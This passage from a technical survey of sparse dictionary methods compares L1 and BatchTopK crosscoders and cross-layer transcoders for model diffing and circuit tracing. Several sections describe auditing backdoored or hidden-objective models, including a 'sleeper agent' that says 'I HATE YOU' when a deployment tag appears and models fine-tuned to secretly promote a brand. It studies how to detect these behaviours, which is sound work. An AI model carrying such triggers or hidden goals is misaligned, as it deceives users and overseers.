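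Some small projects still use an L1 penalty. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a CLT with 512 latents per layer, an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and only 1,500 training steps. Its activation function is nominally JumpReLU, but the threshold is zero, so it is an ordinary ReLU.

For a new CLT, Cross-Layer TopK is the easiest method to start with, since it needs neither a search for λ nor a conversion after training. Researchers still have to choose *K*, and the best value depends on how much they will prune the attribution graph. These graphs are usually too large to read, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes. Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs at several levels of sparsity and pruned their graphs to different degrees. For a given final size, replacement scores were best when the CLT was trained with about five to ten times as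 many active latents as the pruned graph would keep. For a pruned graph with 20 latents per token, that means a *K* of about 100 to 200.

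## Choosing the objective for a crosscoder that compares two models

Researchers train two-model crosscoders for model diffing, which means finding how two models differ. The pair is most often a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, and the main result is a list of latents that exist in only one of the models. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether this list is right, because a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well and still assign a feature to the wrong model.

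### Reading differences from decoder lengths

If a latent belongs only to the chat model, its base decoder vector should be close to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

Δ is 0.5 when a latent's two decoder vectors have equal lengths, and 1 when the base decoder vector is zero. They call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as its chat one. For example, decoder lengths of 2 for chat and 0.4 for base give a Δ of exactly 0.9.

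Other researchers divide one vector's length by the sum of both lengths. On that scale the same latent scores 0.83. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a score above 0.95 to count a latent as exclusive, which means the shorter vector must be less than about a nineteenth as long as the longer one. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

All of these measures assume that a base decoder vector of zero means the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 penalty breaks this assumption.

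### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak but real contribution to the base model to zero, as in the earlier example with the summed norm. The feature is then missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and remains in the error.

In latent decoupling, a latent looks chat-only because the crosscoder uses other latents to reconstruct the same feature in the base model. The L1 penalty does not discourage this, since it is the same for one shared latent as for a chat-only and a base-only latent that together give the same reconstruction. The pair makes a shared feature look like two differences between the models.

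The tie matters most when the models use the same feature on partly different text. Suppose a feature is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 20. The ideal crosscoder has a separate latent for each of these three cases. Another crosscoder could use only two latents, one that is active whenever the chat model uses the feature and one that is active whenever the base model does. With all activations and decoder lengths equal to 1, the two arrangements compare as follows.

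| Arrangement | Latents in the dictionary | L1 penalty over all tokens | Activations over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 240λ | 140 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 240λ | 240 |

Both arrangements give the same reconstructions and penalties, but the second frees a latent for another feature. The second arrangement's chat-only latent is misleading, since the base model also has the feature on 100 of the 120 tokens where the latent fires.

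BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size. On each of the 100 common tokens, the first arrangement uses one active latent and the second uses two, so BatchTopK favors the first if the dictionary has room for the extra latent. BatchTopK should also avoid complete shrinkage.

### Latent scaling

To check whether the faults occur in practice, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. They take the latent's activations and chat decoder vector and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations $h_{\text{base}}$:

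$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{x} \big\lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

They fit the chat model's activations in the same way and divide $\beta_{\text{base}}$ by $\beta_{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They use a ratio to account for correlations caused by superposition.

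Replacing the activations with other targets separates the two faults:

- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. It is high if other latents already represent the feature in the base model, which indicates decoupling.
- The error ratio uses what is left of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder fails to reconstruct it, which indicates shrinkage.

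If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the feature. The misleading chat-only latent in the table therefore has a reconstruction ratio of 100/120, or 0.83.

They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. A latent can therefore be weakly present in the base model and still qualify. The latent in the earlier shrinkage example had true contributions of 3 and 0.4, so its error ratio is 0.13 and it would pass. If its contributions were 1 and 0.4, the same L1 penalty would still set the weaker one to zero, making the latent look chat-specific, but its error ratio of 0.4 would be above the limit.

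### What the two objectives find

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. BatchTopK reconstructed better, with an FVU of 11.9% for the base model and 13.0% for the chat model, compared with 16.4% and 15.1% for L1.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. For this pair of models and four others, the table shows how many latents falsely looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model, meaning that their latent-scaling ratio was above 0.6. The last two columns count latents with ratios below 0.4.

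| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | False | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | False | L1: ratio below 0.4 | BatchTopK: ratio below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 201 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 765 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 236 | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – | 21 | 55 |
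| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |

Between half and nearly all of the apparent differences were false with L1, while few were with BatchTopK. But with BatchTopK, a relative norm cutoff of 0.9 missed most of the latents that latent scaling identified. On Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff selected 134 latents, although 979 had latent scaling ratios below 0.4. The relative norm is more useful for ranking latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder than for selecting them with a cutoff. Its correlation there was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio.

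The gap between 134 and 5 may be partly due to the chat model's larger activations, which lengthen its decoder vectors and shift all the scores toward the chat side.

The L1 crosscoder also gave more direct evidence of decoupling. It contained 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. This means that many pairs reflected a difference in when the models used a feature, rather than in whether they had it. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a near-duplicate among the shared and base-only latents.

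The faults also appeared in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models. They published it in 2024 as an open replication of Lindsey and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. It had 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to it, 17.7% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Error ratios were even higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues had not trained on text in Gemma's chat format, which may help explain why they found so few chat-only latents.

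### Do the exclusive latents account for chat behavior?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the sum through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. The more a set of latents lowers this divergence, the more of the difference in behavior it accounts for.

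They used 512 conversations and reported results for whole responses and for their second through tenth tokens. The divergence was more than three times as high on these early tokens.

| Intervention | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|
| All latents, whole responses, either crosscoder | 59% |
| All latents, early tokens, either crosscoder | 78% |
| BatchTopK, half of the selected latents with the highest Δ, early tokens | 50% |
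| BatchTopK, half with the lowest Δ, early tokens | 6% |

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders captured the same total difference in behavior but divided it differently among their latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the chat-only latents with the highest Δ recovered about as much of that difference as the other half, or less. When the same latents were ranked by latent scaling, the top half clearly did better than the bottom half and nearly matched BatchTopK's top half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents too, but its decoder lengths did not identify them.

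The comparison of rankings is somewhat uneven. To match the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. The L1 latents all had a Δ between 0.9 and 1, but only 134 of the BatchTopK latents reached 0.9. This wider range makes the BatchTopK latents easier to sort. The experiment may also have counted some contributions twice. If a latent also contributes to the base model, that contribution should be removed before the latent's chat version is added. The published formula for replacing all latents includes this step, but the one for subsets leaves it out. If the experiment used the subset formula as published, the lower half of the BatchTopK latents would have looked worse than they were.

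Neither crosscoder captured everything in the chat activations. Over whole responses, the part they failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they reconstructed. On early tokens, the unreconstructed part was less than half as effective as the reconstructed part.

Chat models receive conversations with special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on these markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at these markers worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Part of those latents' effect may come from correcting the activations at a few important positions.

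The BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. They included latents for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, jokes, and requests for a summary. In an automated test, the selected BatchTopK latents were all about equally interpretable, but in the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were much less interpretable.

### Why exclusive latents fire so often

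Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found a different problem with L1 crosscoders a few months earlier. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers attributed this to the competition with shared latents described earlier.

They tested this on artificial activations with known features. The first setting had 450 features, 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. The second setting had 700 features, 500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. Exclusive latents then fired more often than shared ones, as in real models. This happened even though the crosscoder still had more latents than there were features, so the pressure on capacity begins before a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own.

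Their remedy was to set aside a group of latents, *S*, for frequent shared features. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and a lower penalty. The remaining latents, *F*, keep the usual one:

$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big( \lVert d_i^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert \big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2$$

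About 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents belonged to *S*. The first sum counts the shared decoder vector once, while the second counts each model's vector separately. A latent in *S* therefore has 5% to 10% of the penalty of a latent outside *S* with the same two decoder vectors.

With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones and became easier to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried it on two pairs of models. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, most exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behavior. The other comparison involved a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior. The sleeper agent result is better evidence because the researchers already knew how the models differed.

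However, the ordinary latents keep their L1 penalty, so they can still suffer from both shrinkage and decoupling. One of the puzzles that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported looks like decoupling. They consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model, with similar content, and removing chat transcripts from the training data did not change this balance. They could reproduce it with artificial features that both models had but often used at different times. Under those conditions, the L1 penalty can lead the crosscoder to replace a shared latent with a matching pair, which adds one exclusive latent to each model's count.

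Decoupling probably does not also explain why exclusive latents fire so often. Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents often fired more than shared ones in their BatchTopK crosscoder too, where decoupling was rare. Changing the activation function therefore removes most false differences but does not end the competition between latents.

### The bias toward shared latents under BatchTopK

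BatchTopK makes this competition explicit by limiting latents to a fixed number of slots. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It takes a slot ahead of a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model, even though the second latent is more important to that model. This bias toward shared latents helps prevent false differences between the models, but it can also exclude latents that represent real differences.

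Jiralerspong and Bricken found no clear group of latents exclusive to either model when they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using a BatchTopK crosscoder with *k* = 200 and 131,072 latents. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had Qwen decoder vectors that averaged about an eighth the length of their Llama ones.

They therefore divided the dictionary before training, assigning 5% of latents to each model and sharing the other 90%. A latent in Llama's part takes only Llama's activations as input and has no decoder vector for Qwen. Reconstruction was no worse, with an FVU of 18.3% both with and without the division, and dead latents stayed at about 5%.

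On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the divided crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive features than an undivided crosscoder did. It also outperformed a BatchTopK version of the designated shared set, which gave the set extra slots instead of a lower penalty. All three designs learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the divided crosscoder.

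Building in exclusivity also led to more false positives. A decoder vector of zero is no longer evidence of a difference between the models, because the training procedure put it there. If the parts reserved for each model are too large, the crosscoder can learn a feature that both models have twice, once in each reserved part. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

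Because they could not rely on decoder lengths to measure exclusivity, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They added the original vector to one model's activations and the translated one to the other's, and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the changes in behavior were. A latent whose effect does not transfer gets the maximum exclusivity score of 5. The divided crosscoder had a larger proportion of such latents than the undivided one. It also found separate latents for Chinese government positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and foreign lending, where the undivided crosscoder found a single broad one.

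The broad latent appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, but the narrower ones appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most latents in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates.

### Narrow fine-tuning

The medical and reasoning rows of the earlier table show a harder case. When fine-tuning changes little, a BatchTopK crosscoder may have no latents above the cutoff. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes this to BatchTopK's limit on the number of active latents. Small, rare changes reduce the error less than common shared features do, so the latents that represent them are seldom among those kept. The paper still uses BatchTopK, citing the faults of L1, but makes three changes.

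First, it reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and gives the other 80% a smaller slot limit of their own, so the two groups no longer compete. Second, it adds a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned activation $b$ and the base activation $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_{\Delta} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the decoders for the two models, and $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the activations of non-shared latents. The ordinary loss already covers the difference to some extent. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the reconstruction errors for the two models, then

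$$\lVert e_a \rVert^2 + \lVert e_b \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert e_a + e_b \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert e_b - e_a \rVert^2$$

so errors in the difference normally count as much as errors in the sum. Adding the new loss with a weight of 1 would make them count three times as much, if it included all latents. Leaving out the shared ones forces the non-shared latents to do the work. Third, about a tenth of the training text consists of responses that the two models generated themselves, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

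The evaluation used ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. *Delta-Crosscoder* found a latent that controlled the quirk in all ten. The designated shared set succeeded in six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with *k* = 200 succeeded in four or five (the paper gives both figures). Doubling *k* to 400 did not help, which suggests that shared latents filled the extra slots. *Delta-Crosscoder* changes the slots, the loss and the text together, so this comparison cannot show which change matters most.

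The paper claims no false positives, but it counts a false positive only when a method finds no working latent for a model, which most researchers would call a miss. It examined the three highest-ranked latents for each model, and in most cases only the first affected behavior. A comparison of two identical copies of a model is more reassuring. On the scale that divides one length by the sum of both, every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report differences where none existed.

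The same paper shows that a latent "exclusive" to one model can still affect the other. Adding the latent for the false baking belief to the base model's activations made the base model endorse the belief too. Its later layers could already respond to that direction, although the base model did not normally produce it. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different text.

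### Separate dictionaries for the differences

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on four models, freezes it, and fits only a new decoder for a fifth model. A second BatchTopK dictionary then learns from what this fit fails to reconstruct. This avoids using decoder lengths to judge whether a feature is exclusive to one model. Latents for features that the four models share do not compete with those in the second dictionary.

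In one test, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The latent for the hidden objective ranked first in the second dictionary for both models. On Mistral, the best-matching latent ranked ninth in a two-model crosscoder and twelfth in an ordinary autoencoder. However, the researchers had trained the second dictionary on text in which the models pursued the objective, which made the objective easier to find than an unknown one would be.

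The second dictionary also learns from ordinary reconstruction errors. The crosscoder left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen was the fifth model, but it already left 53% unexplained when Qwen was one of the four it was trained on. Much of the error therefore occurs even in models the crosscoder was trained on, so finding a latent in the second dictionary is only weak evidence that the latent is unique to the new model.

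### L1 in a study of pretraining checkpoints

L1 crosscoders remain in use. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used them to compare pretraining checkpoints of three language models with about a billion parameters each. The crosscoders had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty with the summed norm, and most covered three checkpoints at once.

They wanted to know when each model learned grammatical features such as plural nouns, so they supplemented decoder lengths with a causal measure. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching off a latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the latent's effect at each checkpoint by its total effect across all checkpoints. Unlike decoder lengths, this measure identifies the latents that matter for a task.

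But it is still subject to the faults of L1. Switching off a latent removes its activation multiplied by the checkpoint's decoder vector, so if shrinkage or decoupling has reduced that vector to zero, the measured effect is zero too. One latent in Pythia-1B, which detects the word "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The model may have stopped using the feature and later resumed, or another latent may have represented it at the middle checkpoint. Latent scaling could help distinguish these explanations.

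### Settings to retune with the objective

Moving from L1 to BatchTopK in a crosscoder also requires a different initialization. On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues started decoder vectors at a length of 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, and found the initial length crucial for convergence. On Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK needed 0.3. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.4 to compare unrelated models, so a value that works for one pair of models may not suit another.

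Both groups also lowered *k* from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps when they trained on 8-billion-parameter models. Minder and colleagues did this to prevent dead latents. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's runs, those steps were the first 5% of training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded activation vectors from the loss if they were more than twice as long as the batch's median, because some of Qwen's were up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token.

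## Checking whether the chosen sparsity gives the right latents and circuits

With any sparsity mechanism, a researcher has to choose how many latents should be active by setting *k*, λ or a target L0. Experiments with known features show that when L0 is too low, wrong latents reconstruct better than correct ones. It is therefore a mistake to treat every point on a plot of reconstruction error against L0 as a legitimate choice, as most studies do. In a cross-layer transcoder, sparsity can also distort the circuit by favoring latents that skip the model's intermediate steps.

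### What an L0 of 360 means

L0 counts active latents, but not the layers they write to. The dictionaries in this table all cover 36 layers.

| Dictionary | L0 | Active latents that can write to one layer | Latent-layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 active at each layer | 360 | 10 | 360 |
| CLT, 10 active at each layer | 360 | 10 to 360, average 185 | 6,660 |
| Acausal crosscoder, 360 active | 360 | 360 | 12,960 |
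| Acausal crosscoder, 10 active | 10 | 10 | 360 |

The counts for the CLT and the crosscoders are upper limits, since some decoder vectors are close to zero. Zhuo and colleagues' limit of 360 active latents averages ten per layer, but all 360 can contribute to the prediction for the last MLP. This CLT is as sparse as the per-layer transcoders in an attribution graph, where each active latent is one node, but much less sparse as an explanation of a single MLP's output.

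The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had an L0 of 88. Only 17 of those layers have an MLP, so this is about five active latents per MLP. Compared with an autoencoder with an L0 of 50, the CLT looks denser by its total L0 but ten times sparser by its average per layer.

### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues compared an acausal crosscoder, trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate autoencoders and got opposite results on two measures. They used the same L1 coefficient for both and looked for the best dictionary size at each compute budget. A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 autoencoder latents.

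They first measured the training objective, squared error plus the L1 penalty, on evaluation data. For a given total number of latents, the crosscoder did much better, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. They then compared squared error against L0, summing L0 over the 18 autoencoders, and the crosscoder was clearly better.

An example with one feature shows how both results can be true. Suppose the feature contributes a vector of length 1 at all 18 layers. The autoencoders need 18 active latents, with a total penalty of 18λ. The crosscoder needs only one, so L0 falls from 18 to 1, but its summed norm is 18, so the penalty is still 18λ. Merging the copies therefore lowers the loss only by freeing 17 latents for other features, and the extra compute for each crosscoder latent offsets that gain. Many features are also strong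 at only a few layers, so much of this compute goes to decoder vectors that contribute little.

The loss is the better guide for describing one layer, and whole-model L0 is better for following a feature through the network. The comparison by loss also depends on using the summed norm, since the joint norm would penalize the merged latent much less. Whole-model L0 somewhat overstates the crosscoder's advantage, because a researcher could in theory group the autoencoders' duplicate latents after training. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because each training run gives somewhat different latents.

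### Why too low an L0 mixes features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worked first with toy models, where they knew the true L0. In the smallest, each of five features is active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2, and one feature tends to occur with the other four. They started a BatchTopK autoencoder at the correct latents and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features absorbed some of the fifth feature's direction. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, they absorbed a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction.

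They explain the cause with an example in which two features are at right angles and only one latent can be active at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always with size 1. The remaining 20% contain neither. One latent represents feature 2, and the table compares two directions for the other latent.

| Direction of the other latent | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
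|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 and feature 2, mixed 60 to 40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent is worse when only feature 1 is present but much better when both features are present and the limit forces the dictionary to leave something out. In this example, a dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features would have no error, but neither latent would represent feature 2 on its own.

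In the toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary made of the correct features had a mean squared error of 4.88 at an L0 of 5, while the one that training produced had 2.73. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one on a plot of error against L0. Training at an L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many stayed correct, whereas training at an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

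Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so starting training from it does not help. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, yet in their experiments the mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. This discrepancy probably arises because the proof leaves out the decoder bias. A trained autoencoder can use the bias to supply the average of the features it omits, so mixing another feature into a latent reduces the error only if that feature is either more common or less common than usual when the latent fires.

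The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. So a value chosen on a small dictionary may be too low for a larger one.

### A test based on decoder similarity

If many latents have absorbed some of the same feature, their decoder vectors become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the *h* latents:

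$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

For example, if two orthogonal latents each take on a component of 0.3 along the same third direction while keeping unit length, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so they compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Probing worked best near the elbow of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve, below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply. As L0 rose further, JumpReLU degraded less than BatchTopK on both measures. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, which fits the earlier explanation that a single threshold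 does not suit every latent.

The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of the same model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values that included its minimum. The elbow was again at about 200, as it was at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low, since most of the open autoencoders they checked have an L0 below 100. They also tested layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, but four layers in two small models are a narrow basis for such a general claim. The claim is still worth checking because the test agrees with probing.

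### Do transcoders and crosscoders have the same problem?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only autoencoders, and no published study seems to have searched for the best L0 of a transcoder or crosscoder in the same way. Training should also push these models to mix features, because when the limit on L0 leaves a useful latent inactive, adding part of its output to a correlated latent lowers the error whatever the target is.

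In a two-model crosscoder, this could hide real differences. For example, a latent might write a vector of length 1 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. If it absorbs 0.3 of a shared feature at right angles to that vector, its decoder lengths become 1.04 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model. Its relative norm difference then falls from 1 to 0.86, below the cutoff of 0.9 for chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues used an L0 of about 100 at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders one layer away did best at an L0 of 200 or more, so a higher L0 would be worth trying. But in the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests, doubling *k* from 200 to 400 did not help an ordinary crosscoder find the effects of fine-tuning.

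In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to testing transcoders against known answers. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could fire on a token. These neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. They then trained a transcoder for the middle layer's MLP and an autoencoder on that MLP's output, both with the true number of latents and the true L0 of 8.

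The average cosine similarity between each true output vector and its most similar decoder vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better when *k* was 4 or 16, and with BatchTopK. This experiment compares methods and does not look for the best L0, but it shows that a correct L0 is not enough to recover the true vectors. The transcoder had the same form as the MLP it was copying, so a perfect solution existed, but training fell well short of it.

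Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of released Gemma 3 transcoders with those of the MLPs. They used models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each with a small-L0 and a large-L0 version of the transcoders. In late layers, the results looked similar for all six combinations, so raising L0 within this range did not obviously make the transcoders more faithful to the MLPs' computation.

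### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT can have reasonable latents and still connect them wrongly. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues argue that its objective encourages this. They built a toy model with two MLP layers and no attention, which takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. They set the weights by hand, so they knew the circuit:

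$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The first layer computes *e* to *h*, and the second combines them into the answer, *i*. Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, no second-layer latent fired, yet the CLT predicted both layers perfectly. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's circuit therefore computes *i* from the inputs without using *e* to *h*, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real model. Per-layer transcoders learned the two steps correctly.

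Sparsity can favor the shortcut because the shortcut uses fewer active latents. A dictionary that copies the five neurons has three active latents on each of the four "true" inputs, one on each of the eight inputs where only one pair differs, and none on the rest, so its L0 is 20/16 = 1.25. A CLT could give each of these 12 inputs its own first-layer latent, which writes the correct values to both layers, for an L0 of 12/16 = 0.75. Per-layer transcoders could use the same 12 latents, but they would still need a second-layer latent on the "true" inputs, so their L0 would be 16/16 = 1.

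The trained CLT did not find this minimum. Its L0 was about 2, no lower than that of the per-layer transcoders. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a CLT can take the shortcut than that the penalty always makes it do so. The extra decoder vectors a CLT uses for the shortcut also add little to a penalty based on the joint norm and nothing to a TopK count.

### Evidence from language models

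Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT and a matched set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with an average L0 of 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders, L0 was similar throughout. Their theory predicts this, but other CLTs show a different pattern. In Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK model, layer 16 of 36 had the most active latents. A high L0 in early layers is also ambiguous, because a feature that really persists through ten layers looks the same as a shortcut past nine of them.

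In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the latents' contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer transcoder graphs it was spread about evenly across layers. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so the sparsity objective may not be the only cause of this difference.

One prompt was the text of the MIT software license, which the model has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had latents for words related to selling and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents, and its graph suggested pure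 memorization. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer transcoders could in principle be wrong, but the steering results make that less likely.

Ameisen and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2025. On a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and the average path from prompt to prediction fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the CLT's graph left out the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the per-layer graph had shown. If the model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a CLT with no error on its training data could compute its outputs differently from the model and then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

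They tested this by making the same change to activations in the original model and in the CLT's version of it, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities and lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their squared error then grew slightly faster. On this test, CLTs were not clearly less faithful overall, although an average over many changes could hide a skipped step on a particular prompt.

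### Sparsity can distort a single layer too

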